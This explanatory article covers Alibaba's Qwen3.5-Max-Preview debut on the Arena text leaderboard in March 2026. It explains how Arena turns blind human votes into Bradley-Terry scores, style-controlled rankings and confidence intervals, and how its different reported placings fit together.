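# Qwen3.5-Max-Preview's debut on the LM Arena leaderboard in March 2026

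## Alibaba, Qwen and Arena in March 2026

On 19 March 2026, Arena, a website that ranks artificial intelligence models by user votes, added Qwen3.5-Max-Preview to its text leaderboard, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The model came from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which had not yet released it. Its score of 1464 placed Alibaba fifth among model companies worldwide and first among Chinese ones. Alibaba Cloud immediately publicised the result as a success for its upcoming flagship model.

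Qwen3.5-Max-Preview is a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A preview is a version that a developer shows, or lets people test, before releasing the finished model. Such models can be hard to evaluate. A program can mark a sum or a multiple-choice question, but much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a letter to a landlord or an explanation of a diagnosis, has no single right answer. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, gave this as their reason for building the site that became Arena, where they asked people to compare answers instead.

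Arena calls one such comparison a battle. The user types a prompt and gets two answers side by side, from two models whose names the site hides until the user votes for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the official rankings include only votes that users cast while the names are hidden. Users can also compare two models they pick by name, but those votes do not count. After each vote, the site draws a new pair of models, even if the user continues the same chat. Arena uses the wins and losses from many battles to compute one score per model, on a scale like that of chess ratings.

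Users write the questions and judge the answers, so there is no fixed test. Nobody checks whether the winning answer was correct.

### From Berkeley project to company

The site opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. It has described its beginnings as "a scrappy academic project from UC Berkeley", the work of a handful of doctoral students and undergraduates. Its first leaderboard used about 4,700 votes from 24 April to 1 May to rank nine models, most of them small by present standards. Vicuna-13B, a chatbot from LMSYS, the research collective that ran the site, came first with 1169 points. Most of the prompts were in English. Zheng and colleagues had begun to add proprietary models such as ChatGPT by the time they published.

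LMSYS made Chatbot Arena a separate project in September 2024. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) said it was time for the platform "to graduate and stand on its own", with its own web address and more independence, though LMSYS would stay a close partner. The founders later turned the platform into a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which they announced on 17 April 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025). They promised that the leaderboard would never favour or disfavour any provider. They admitted that they had not fully worked out how to make money, but expected AI companies to want neutral evaluations of their models.

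That expectation proved right. The company launched its first paid evaluation product in September 2025, and its customers now include model developers and businesses that use the models. Investors put in $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026. The second round, which LMArena (2026) announced on 6 January, valued the company at $1.7 billion, nearly three times its valuation in May 2025. One of the two lead investors was UC Investments, which manages the money of the university where the project began. On 28 January the company renamed itself Arena. In its post on the new name, Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and 60 million conversations a month.

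Alibaba's announcement of its March result gets this history wrong. Alibaba Cloud describes the leaderboard as independent and says that LMSYS, "an open-source research organization", maintains it. By then LMSYS had not run the site for eighteen months. The operator was a venture-funded company that sells services to some of the firms whose models it ranks. This is not evidence that anyone tilted Alibaba's score, but the operator was not the kind of organization Alibaba described. Alibaba also wrote that "developers" do the voting. Some voters are, but Arena lets anyone vote and counts students, enthusiasts and everyday users among its voters.

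### The Qwen family

Alibaba began testing Qwen (in full, Tongyi Qianwen) in April 2023, the same month that Chatbot Arena opened. The name now covers a large family of models. Many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model on their own machines and adapt it. Others are proprietary and stay on Alibaba's servers, and customers use them through an app or pay to connect their own software.

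Up to March 2026, Alibaba's "Max" models were proprietary, and the company used them to compete with its strongest rivals. Qwen2.5-Max came out in January 2025. In *Alibaba launches new AI model that it says outperforms DeepSeek*, a report for the Alibaba-owned *South China Morning Post*, Zhou wrote that the company claimed the model had beaten DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, on certain benchmarks, and had also done better than OpenAI's GPT-4o and a large model from Meta. Qwen3-Max, which has more than a trillion parameters, followed in September 2025. A preview of it joined Arena's text leaderboard on 8 September, and a version dated 23 September joined on the 30th.

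Qwen3.5 was Alibaba's new generation of models when the Max preview appeared. Alibaba had been releasing the series since Chinese New Year's Eve, in mid-February 2026, and by the time of the announcement it comprised eight open-weight models with between 0.8 billion and 397 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Alibaba lists the largest Qwen3.5 model as having 397 billion parameters in total and 17 billion active, meaning that the model uses only about 4 per cent of its parameters for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. A computer that runs the model has to hold all 397 billion in memory, but the calculation for each token is closer to that of a 17-billion-parameter model. Arena's label for the model, qwen3.5-397b-a17b, contains both figures.

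Alibaba Cloud calls this model Qwen3.5-Plus and says that it outperforms well-known models with two or three times as many active parameters, but does not name them. Outsiders could test the claim because the weights could be downloaded.

Alibaba Cloud described the Max preview as a preview of the "next-generation flagship model" and published its Arena score and some of its placings, including those for mathematics and expert-level prompts. It did not disclose the model's total or active parameter count, its price, or where or when customers could use it. It also published no technical report on how it had built or trained the model, and no results from tests outside Arena. Alibaba did not confirm whether the model was, as its name might suggest, a larger relative of the 397-billion-parameter model with the same division between total and active parameters.

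In March 2026, Arena votes were therefore nearly the only evidence for judging the model, and they covered only text. Several of the smaller Qwen3.5 models also appeared on Arena's programming leaderboard, and the 397-billion-parameter model appeared on its image leaderboard as well, but the Max preview was on neither. GMT8 Press' *Ali (09988) Qwen3.5-Max-Preview stunning debut, topping the LM Arena China charts* repeated a rumour that the official Qwen3.5-Max would arrive shortly, but the next Max model on Arena's text leaderboard, on 30 April, was a preview of Qwen3.6-Max.

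### Upheaval at Alibaba

The good result came during a difficult month for Alibaba. Lin Junyang, the head of its Qwen model division, resigned on 4 March, the third senior Qwen executive to leave since the start of the year. *Head of Alibaba's Qwen AI division resigns* (Pan and Chen, 2026) quotes his post on X, "Bye my beloved Qwen", which he left unexplained. *Qwen Core Team Resigns* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) reports farewell posts from Binyuan Hui, another leading figure in the team, and Kaixin Li, a core contributor to Qwen3.5.

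It is not clear why Lin left. CnTechPost's *Alibaba's top AI scientist resigns as Qwen team faces restructuring* (2026) discussed the resignation alongside a possible reorganisation of the team and Alibaba's attempt to balance open models with making money from AI. Those two aims were in tension because a company earns nothing directly when someone downloads its model and runs it elsewhere. Lin did not name this tension as the cause of his departure.

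The Qwen app had 203 million monthly users in February, up from 31 million in January, according to figures from the tracking site AICPB.com that Pan and Chen cite. That made it third in the world, behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Doubao, from Alibaba's rival ByteDance. The growth followed expensive promotions by Chinese technology companies over the Lunar New Year holidays. A timeline by Caixin Global (2026) suggests a less steep rise, with more than 100 million monthly users by 17 January, but its figure includes computers as well as phones. The timeline also reports that Alibaba's Hong Kong shares fell by more than a fifth from their recent high during February and March.

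Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026) describes a letter to staff on 5 March in which the company confirmed Lin's resignation, promised more resources for AI and set up a task force to speed up work on its foundation models. The group's chief executive Eddie Wu, its chief technology officer Wu Zeming, and Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer Zhou Jingren were to coordinate the task force. Zhou remained in charge of Tongyi Laboratory, the research arm that develops the models.

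On 16 March, three days before the debut on Arena, Alibaba announced that it was gathering its AI work into a new business group, the Alibaba Token Hub, headed by Eddie Wu. Tokens are the units of text that models process, and TechNode (2026) describes the group's purpose as creating, distributing and applying them, from basic research to products for companies. PYMNTS's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Divisions to Power the Agent Economy* lists the group's parts as Tongyi Laboratory, a business line that provides technical infrastructure for AI, the unit behind the Qwen assistant, a new unit called Wukong that builds a workplace platform for enterprises, and a unit for new applications. Reuters connected the move with the questions about Alibaba's AI strategy that Lin's exit had raised. Tongyi Laboratory became a full business unit only on 8 April, when Zhou also took the title of chief AI architect,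 according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026).

Qwen3.5-Max-Preview was listed on Arena fifteen days after Lin resigned. That is too little time to train a flagship model, so it was very probably built largely by the team as it was under him. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how Alibaba's models would perform under the new arrangement.

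### The Chinese competitors

Alibaba ranked first among Chinese companies. Deep News' *Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Max-Preview Tops LMArena Ranking, Surpassing GPT-4 and Claude-4* listed five Chinese companies in the top ten of Arena's company ranking: Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu, Moonshot and Baidu.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, was Alibaba's most important commercial competitor and was ahead by most measures other than this leaderboard. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that ByteDance's Doubao had 145 million daily users over the Spring Festival, compared with 40 million for Qwen. It also reported that ByteDance had 1,500 people working on basic models, while Alibaba had 600 in Tongyi Laboratory and 100 on Qwen. Alibaba's capital spending grew by 44 per cent in 2025, to about 124 billion yuan, but was still below ByteDance's roughly 150 billion. ByteDance had also hired Zhou Chang, an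 AI specialist, from Alibaba in 2024.

Zhipu and Moonshot are younger and much smaller companies that depend on their models, Zhipu on the GLM series and Moonshot on Kimi. Baidu, which runs China's best-known search engine, develops the ERNIE models. All four rivals had put a new generation on Arena's text leaderboard that winter: Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in January, Zhipu's GLM-5 on 11 February and ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, in preview, on 15 February. Alibaba's preview was at least a month newer than any model it had to beat for first place among Chinese models.

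DeepSeek, the start-up whose R1 model had made Chinese AI famous abroad in early 2025, was not in the top ten. Its most recent entry on the text leaderboard, DeepSeek V3.2, dated from 4 December 2025, and that model's successor did not arrive until 23 April.

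## How Arena turns votes into a score

Arena ranks Alibaba and its rivals by fitting a statistical model to the results of battles. In each battle, the user can vote for the left or right answer, call a tie, or choose "both are bad". A user who cannot decide can keep chatting with the same two models. In *Chatbot Arena: An Open Platform for Evaluating LLMs by Human Preference*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) chose this design over asking users to grade answers because it is hard to hold many thousands of strangers to one grading standard.

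People can vote more than once in a session, and all of their votes count. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 70 per cent of votes are the first in their session, and that the longest session in the data had 118 votes.

### From wins to strengths

The share of battles a model wins would be a poor score, because it depends on the opponents. A model that mostly met weak rivals would look strong. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by giving every competitor one positive number, its strength *s*, and assuming that the chance of a win depends only on the two strengths involved:

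$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

If A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 2, A should win three battles in five, which is odds of 3 to 2. If B has the same odds against a third model, C, the odds multiply, so A should beat C by 9 to 4, or 69 per cent of the time, even if A and C have never been in a battle together. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models even when many pairs have few battles or none.

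*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to a 1929 paper by Zermelo and its formalisation by Bradley and Terry in 1952. It lists sport, psychometrics and social choice among the method's uses. Three hundred AI models form 44,850 pairs, and the Bradley–Terry model describes all of them with only 299 numbers. This can work only if the AI models have one consistent order of strength. If users preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of strengths could reproduce their votes.

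Arena estimates the strengths by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Each battle becomes a row of data with one column per model: +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. The outcome is 1 if the left model won and 0 if it lost. The regression gives each model a coefficient β, which is the natural logarithm of its strength, and the predicted chance that the left model wins is

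$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_{\text{left}} - \beta_{\text{right}})}}$$

A computer then searches for the coefficients that best fit the actual votes, meaning those with the lowest average cross-entropy loss over all battles. The loss for each battle is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual result. A 90 per cent prediction has a loss of 0.105 if it is right and 2.303 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily.

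Ties need a separate rule because the formula covers only wins and losses. In *Chatbot Arena: New models & Elo system update* (2023), LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss for each side.

### From strengths to 1464

The coefficients are small numbers, so Arena converts them to the scale of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Adding 50 points to every model's score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores. Arena therefore sets the level of the text leaderboard by fixing the score of Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, at 1114 points, with a margin of ±0.0.

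A score of 1464 is 350 points above Mixtral's. That gap gives odds of 10 to the power of 350/400, or about 7.5 to 1, so Qwen3.5-Max-Preview would be expected to beat Mixtral in about 88 per cent of battles. The score is not a percentage and has no maximum. A different fixed point would give a different score for the same performance. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package LMArena uses to compute its leaderboards, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first with 1124 points, although it had 1465 on one of the site's leaderboards in November 2025.

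Leads are more useful than levels. If *d* is the number of points between two models, the stronger one should win with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A model with 1502 points leads one with 1464 by 38 points. Dividing 38 by 400 gives 0.095, and 10 to the power of 0.095 is 1.245. The odds are therefore 1.245 to 1, so the higher-scoring model should win about 55 per cent of decisive battles. With a lead of 9 points, it should win about 51 per cent.

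| Lead in points | Odds | Expected share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.05 to 1 | 51.3% |
| 38 | 1.24 to 1 | 55.4% |
| 100 | 1.78 to 1 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 3.16 to 1 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |

A model with a 9-point lead would win 513 out of a thousand battles without ties. Someone who used both models for a day would have trouble noticing the difference.

These percentages are exact win rates only if there are no ties. Because a tie counts as half a win, the fitted figure is a share of points, as in a chess tournament. If a third of battles ended in ties, a model with a 38-point lead would win about 39 per cent of all battles and lose 28 per cent, which means it would win 58 per cent of the battles that didn't end in a tie. The usual reading of 55 per cent is close enough for most purposes.

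### Why Arena dropped Elo

People often call these numbers Elo scores, after the chess rating system, which Arena used at first. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the current code fits a Bradley-Terry model and uses only Elo's scale.

Elo updates a player's rating after each game by adding a constant, *K*, times the difference between the actual and the expected result. With a *K* of 32, a player who beats an equal opponent gains 16 points. These running updates make recent games count more than old ones, which makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline.

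Elo can track players whose skill changes, and it lets organisers in different places update ratings separately. Arena has little use for either advantage, because most of its competitors do not change and it has the whole history of battles in one place. LMSYS also found that ratings updated after each battle varied considerably. It tried tuning *K*, then shuffled the battles into 1,000 different orders and combined the results, which steadied the ratings but produced confidence intervals that were too wide. The Bradley-Terry model ignores the order of battles, so a vote from last year counts as much as one from yesterday. Switching to it left the rankings almost the same and gave better estimates of their uncertainty.

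The assumption that models don't change is weaker for proprietary models, because a company can alter one without changing its name. Arena at first pooled the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1201 and the June version scored 1152, though changes in the users and opponents may explain part of the gap. Arena has since tried to tie each entry to a specific version.

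Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a comparison in which Elo rankings depended heavily on how users configured the system, while Glicko, a system from e-sports, gave the most consistent results. Bradley-Terry rankings could be accurate, but only when each model had a similar number of comparisons. Otherwise, a newer model could appear stronger than it was, which is a reason for caution about any model's first score, including Qwen3.5-Max-Preview's. Arena's main protections are a minimum number of votes, a reweighting of battles and a published margin of error.

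### Style control

A long answer with headings and bullet points can win votes that a short, correct one would not. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for this, called style control. It adds four features of the answers to the regression: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the regression uses the difference between the two answers' values divided by the sum of those values. A 20-token gap therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

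The prediction now has an extra term for every feature:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

Here each *z* is a normalised difference in one style feature, and each γ measures how much that feature sways voters. Arena estimates the β and γ coefficients together. If long answers tend to win regardless of which model writes them, the length coefficient accounts for that advantage, so the models' coefficients don't include it.

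Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If "normalised" means measured in standard deviations, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer gained the equivalent of about 43 points, more than the 38-point lead in the example above.

With all four style features controlled, xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two places did not change. Removing style control reverses these shifts, raising models that write long, heavily formatted answers and lowering terse ones.

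Style control is now the default on the text leaderboard, so a text score quoted without qualification, such as 1464, is normally style-controlled. Arena also publishes the text results without style control. The uncontrolled score predicts which model's answers people will choose as the models write them, while the controlled score estimates which they would choose if the answers matched in length and formatting. When the scores are style-controlled, the 55 per cent in the worked example refers to these matched answers.

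LMSYS acknowledged that the analysis is observational, which is its main weakness. Nobody randomly varied the length of answers to measure the effect on votes. A model that sets out its reasoning step by step may write an answer that is both longer and better, and the regression can then attribute some of the effect of quality to length. A controlled score may therefore underrate models that are thorough for good reason. The four features also leave out other traits that may appeal to voters, such as emotional expressiveness, which Arena later studied in a similar way.

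The effects of style also differ between tasks, so in August 2025 Arena made the plain Bradley-Terry model the default again for its search leaderboard. In May 2026, when it changed which votes count, Arena added more correction terms to the text regression.

### Margins of error and the weight of a battle

Different users voting on a different day would have produced a slightly different score, and the confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. A score written as 1464±9 has an interval from 1455 to 1473. Arena uses the conventional 95 per cent level, which means that if it could repeat the voting many times, about 95 per cent of the resulting intervals would contain the score that unlimited voting would give.

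Until July 2025, Arena calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. It drew a new set of battles at random from the existing ones, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculated the scores. After many repetitions, the spread of the results showed how far chance could move each score. This method works but takes a lot of computing, because each repetition requires another regression over all the votes.

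On 23 July 2025 Arena replaced its earlier method for calculating intervals with a closed formula, based on the central limit theorem, that computes the variance of each score directly from a single fit. In a comparison, the two methods gave very similar intervals. In LMArena's sample output, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a score of 1124 with a variance of 10.85. Multiplying the square root of the variance, 3.29, by 1.96 gives a margin of about 6.5 points either side of the score. An earlier preview of the same model has a variance of 65.7 and a margin of 16 points.

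The interval covers only chance variation in the votes. It does not account for differences between Arena's users and a company's customers, or between the questions they ask. It may also be somewhat too narrow if the formula treats votes as independent, as such formulas usually do, because votes from the same user, such as the 118 in that longest session, may not be independent.

The same update in July 2025 improved how Arena weights battles. Some pairs of models meet more often than others because new models start with few votes, retired ones can gain no more, and Arena sometimes shows new or leading models more frequently. To compensate, Arena weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pairing appears, so each vote on a rare pairing counts for more.

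Real voters do not fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so a language model's score depends partly on which opponents it has faced. These weights stop Arena's choice of pairings from shifting that score. They would hardly matter if the fit were perfect, because any mix of opponents would eventually lead to the same strengths. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* states that the scores remain unbiased however Arena sets the sampling probabilities. That is a fair claim about pairings, but it does not cover who votes or what they ask. Reweighting also widened the intervals and left more models tied, because a few votes with large weights make the scores more subject to chance.

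### From intervals to ranks

Until November 2025, Arena calculated a model's rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own, so several models could share first place, as they did that October. Each model now has a raw rank, which is its position by score with no ties, and a rank spread, which is the range of places that the intervals allow.

A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own.

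An earlier Alibaba model shows how wide the range of possible ranks can be. On the Expert leaderboard that LMArena published in November 2025, the preview of Qwen3-Max was fifth, with a score of 1462±19. Fifth was the best single estimate of its rank, but its interval ran from 1443 to 1481. No model had an interval entirely above 1481, so its best possible rank was first. Of the other 29 models in the published top 30, 27 had intervals that reached above 1443, so its worst possible rank was 28th or lower.

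The method is deliberately cautious. It places the model at one end of its interval and every rival at the opposite end of theirs, a combination that is very unlikely. Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is also cautious. With margins of ±9, the intervals overlap until the models are 18 points apart, but if their errors are independent, a lead of about 13 points is enough to distinguish them at the 95 per cent level. A 9-point lead would fail both tests, and a 38-point lead would pass both.

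Arena also calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap. This is an even looser standard, because a third model with a very wide interval can make the spreads of two clearly separated models overlap.

### Which votes Arena throws out

Arena filters the votes before calculating scores. According to its changelog, it tightened two of the filters on 14 July 2025, including one for repeated prompts. This filter treats the most frequent 0.5 per cent of prompts as over-represented and keeps only a limited number of battles for each, which removes around 10 per cent of all votes. Without it, a greeting or a popular riddle that thousands of people type in could count for more than a large number of real tasks.

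The other filter protects anonymity. Users sometimes ask a model for its name or maker, and may vote for the brand once they know. Arena uses a language model to find prompts that try to expose such details, and discards those conversations and others associated with them. It labels fewer than 4 per cent of votes this way. Arena used to search conversations for the names of models and companies.

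In September 2025 Arena also began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. Its changelog gives no figure for how many votes this affects. Chiang and colleagues had described a test of this kind in 2024. It compares each vote by a new user with earlier users' votes on the same pair of models and calculates how unusual the new vote is. One odd vote proves little, so the test combines the results over many votes and flags the user only if the pattern would be very unlikely by chance.

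Such a test can catch someone who clicks at random or always backs the weaker model. Because it detects disagreement with the crowd, it could in principle also flag someone with unusual but sincere tastes. It will miss a manipulator who usually votes like everybody else.

Arena also made smaller fixes, removing image requests that users had mistakenly sent to text models and the rare battles that paired a model with itself. On 13 January 2026, two months before Qwen3.5-Max-Preview's debut, it rebuilt its data pipeline to apply the filters more consistently across all votes. The rankings changed very little, which suggests that they had not depended much on the inconsistencies.

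### Preliminary scores

Arena lets companies test unreleased models in battles under code names. If a company later releases such a model, Arena can list it with the votes the model has already received. Since 18 September 2025, Arena has marked these scores as preliminary until the model receives enough new votes after its public release.

All of these votes are blind, so the label does not mean that early voters knew which model they were judging. Arena says it is concerned that prompts and votes may change after a launch. Fresh votes are also useful because companies may test several variants before choosing one to release. A variant that scored high partly by luck is more likely to be chosen, and new votes will tend to lower its score.

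Under Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, to join the leaderboard. A model can appear with a preliminary score before its general release if users can already chat with it on Arena. The company must publicly promise to release it within two weeks of the score and confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the company misses the deadline, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate the public version. The policy is dated six weeks after Qwen3.5-Max-Preview's debut, so it does not establish what conditions applied to the model in March. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adds that the release must be global.

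### Math and Expert prompts

Arena also calculates separate scores for different kinds of prompt, including the two that Alibaba publicised, mathematics and expert-level questions. It follows the same procedure but runs the regression only on battles whose prompts belong to the category.

Language models sort the prompts into categories. Arena chose its classifier by testing candidates on a small set of prompts that four large models had already labelled, where a prompt counted as belonging to a category if at least two of the four put it there. Changing the classifier can therefore change which prompts a category contains. The Math category is separate from the "Mathematical" one in Arena's occupational leaderboards. No one checks the answers in either category, so a persuasive wrong proof can win.

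The Expert category dates from 5 November 2025. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, DeepSeek-V3 classifies each prompt, without the answers, by whether it shows the reasoning and knowledge of an expert in the field. About 5.5 per cent of prompts qualify. An older category, Hard, includes about a third of prompts and requires each to have at least six of seven qualities, such as specificity and technical accuracy. Examples of Expert prompts include a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in game theory, and a question about miscommunication in a railway incident.

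This category contains prompts that a language model classifies as expert-level. Nobody verifies that the people who write them, or vote on the answers, are experts, so Arena's guide to the leaderboard is misleading when it describes the prompts as "created by expert contributors".

Expert prompts do seem to separate the top models better. The top 30 models' scores spanned 84 points on Expert prompts, 66 on Hard ones and 56 on a random selection of all prompts. LMArena used equal numbers of votes for the three sets, because small samples spread scores out by chance. A high placing on Expert is more relevant to difficult work than a high overall placing, but it is much less certain, because the full overall leaderboard has far more votes and therefore narrower intervals. The preview of Qwen3-Max had a margin of ±19 on Expert, compared with ±7 in a table that LMArena computed from its eight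 largest occupational categories.

### From models to companies

Arena's guide defines rank, rank spread, score and votes but gives no rule for ranking companies. The company placings are consistent with ordering each company by its highest-ranked model and ignoring its other models.

A company can therefore rank much higher than its best model. If that model is fifteenth and four rivals own all fourteen models above it, the company is fifth. If those rivals added ten more models that scored higher, the model would drop to twenty-fifth, but the company would stay fifth. Only a company ranked below it could push it down, and one higher-scoring model would be enough.

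Ranking each company by its best model is a reasonable way to compare companies' top offerings, since otherwise a firm could fill the table with near-identical versions. Companies get no extra credit for having several good models, but those that list many have an advantage, because each version is another chance at a lucky score. If the confidence intervals of two companies' best models overlap, the order of the companies is as doubtful as the order of the models, even when the company ranking shows only one number for each.

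## What the March 2026 placings meant

In March 2026, Alibaba ranked fifth among companies, although its best model ranked fourteenth or fifteenth among models. Alibaba Cloud announced the company's place, the model's score of 1464, sixth place on the leaderboard without style control, fifth place in mathematics and tenth on expert-level prompts. It did not announce the model's overall place.

Arena's *March 2026* (2026), a roundup of the month's changes, ranked the model fifteenth overall, third in mathematics and tenth on expert prompts. Anna's *What Is Qwen 3.5-Max?* (2026), a post for CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, also placed it fifteenth on 22 March, and tenth on a separate leaderboard for English prompts. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, a copy of Arena's top 30 from March, after the debut, lists it fourteenth.

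| Figure | Source | Date in 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1464 | Alibaba Cloud | about 20 March | The model's strength on all text prompts, with style control |
| 5th, and 1st in China | Alibaba Cloud | about 20 March | Companies, each by its best model |
| 6th | Alibaba Cloud | about 20 March | Models on all text prompts, without style control |
| 5th | Alibaba Cloud | about 20 March | Models on mathematics prompts |
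| 10th | Alibaba Cloud | about 20 March | Models on expert prompts |
| 15th, with 1464±9 | Anna | 22 March | Models on all text prompts, with style control |
| 10th, with 1481±13 | Anna | 22 March | Models on English prompts |
| 14th, with 1464±9 | CodeSOTA | after 19 March | Models on all text prompts, with style control |
| 15th | Arena | late March | Models on all text prompts, with style control |
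| 3rd | Arena | late March | Models on mathematics prompts |
| 10th | Arena | late March | Models on expert prompts |

Most of these figures measure different things, so they can all be true. They conflict only on the overall rank, given as both fourteenth and fifteenth, and the mathematics rank, given as both third and fifth.

The overall placings are easy to reconcile. In CodeSOTA's copy, Alibaba's model and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat both had 1464 points, with GPT-5.3 Chat one line below. Arena orders models by their exact scores, not the rounded scores shown, and a few new votes could have swapped the two.

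The mathematics placings probably differ because they were taken on different dates. Arena's roundup includes a placing for GPT-5.4 Mini High, which joined the text leaderboard on 26 March, so Arena wrote it at least six days after the press reported Alibaba's figures. New votes could easily have moved a recently added model two places in that time. The roundup may also contain a mistake, because it puts another model, Grok 4.20 Beta Reasoning, seventh on the text leaderboard in one line and eleventh in another.

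### Sixth without style control

The default leaderboard, where the model was about fifteenth, corrects for response style. Alibaba Cloud wrongly described the leaderboard without style control as one that "evaluates raw model quality independent of response style". It also put a score from the default leaderboard next to a rank from the one without style control, for which it gave no score.

The model ranked eight or nine places higher when Arena did not correct for style. It probably won some votes because its answers were longer or more heavily formatted than those of the models around it. Some of the longer answers may also have been better, so sixth place may still have been deserved. Outsiders can compare the model's two scores in Arena's public dataset of past leaderboards, which contains both versions of the text table with publication dates.

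### How many votes there were

Qwen3.5-Max-Preview had about 4,300 votes in CodeSOTA's copy of the leaderboard, the fewest of any model in the top 30. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 29th place, had 103,000 votes and a margin of ±3. Anna reports that Arena marked the Qwen model's overall and English scores as preliminary.

The scores for particular kinds of prompt used only some of those 4,300 votes. AITNT News (2026), a Chinese site, copied Arena's creative-writing results on 25 March. They gave the model 1465±23.6 from 628 votes, with a rank spread from 1st to 51st. A margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, and the figures from the two copies fit this rule well:

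$$23.6 \times \sqrt{\frac{628}{4300}} \approx 9.0$$

Alibaba published the expert placing without a margin of error, but the same rule gives a rough one. If expert prompts made up their usual 5.5 per cent of the model's battles, its expert score came from around 240 votes and had a margin of about ±38 points. That 76-point interval would be nearly as wide as the spread of the top 30 when Arena launched the category. Tenth place on so few votes is weak evidence that the model was better at expert prompts than at others.

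Arena's roundup also lists Alibaba's model, GPT-5.4 Mini High and Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro as newcomers in tenth place on Expert. Unless they were tied, Arena must have taken their placings from different days or different kinds of ranking.

By the same calculation, the English score came from about 2,000 votes, nearly half the total. Arena fits each category separately and the levels can differ, so the model's English score of 1481 should not be read as a 17-point improvement on its overall score. The ranks are a better guide. The model placed tenth in English and fifteenth overall, which suggests that it did at least as well with English speakers as with everyone else, so there is no sign that Chinese-language prompts raised its overall rank.

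### The models and companies ahead

Thirteen models from four American companies scored higher than Qwen3.5-Max-Preview in CodeSOTA's copy of the leaderboard. "Thinking" marks a version that works through a problem at length before it answers, and "High" marks a setting that increases the effort a model puts into this.

| Company | Models ahead, with scores |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking, 1502±6; Claude Opus 4.6, 1501±6; Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, 1474±4; Claude Opus 4.5, 1469±4; Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1465±6 |
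| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 1493±6; Gemini 3 Pro, 1486±4; Gemini 3 Flash, 1475±4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 Beta 1, 1492±7; Grok 4.20 Beta Reasoning, 1481±9; Grok 4.1 Thinking, 1472±4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 High, 1485±9; GPT-5.2 Chat, 1482±6 |

CodeSOTA's copy of the leaderboard seems reliable. BestHub's *Which AI Model Reigns Supreme in 2026?* has the same scores for the top five models, and its exact vote counts match CodeSOTA's rounded ones. CodeSOTA's commentary is less accurate than its table, as it states that xAI had no model in the top five, although Grok 4.20 Beta 1 was fourth.

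Some of the thirteen models ranked above Alibaba's were not clearly ahead of it. Its interval ran from 1455 to 1473. Seven models had intervals entirely above that, so its best possible rank was eighth. The first 27 models in the table all had intervals that reached above 1455, so its worst possible rank was 27th or lower. The votes are therefore consistent with at least twenty different ranks, so it hardly matters whether a list places the model fourteenth or fifteenth.

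Six of the thirteen models ahead of Qwen3.5-Max-Preview had joined the leaderboard in the previous four weeks, according to Arena's changelog, from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 19 February to Grok 4.20 Beta Reasoning on 16 March. Qwen's score would have ranked about eighth in mid-February.

Taking only each company's best model produces the company ranking that Alibaba publicised:

| Place | Company | Best score |
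|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 1502±6 |
| 2 | Google | 1493±6 |
| 3 | xAI | 1492±7 |
| 4 | OpenAI | 1485±9 |
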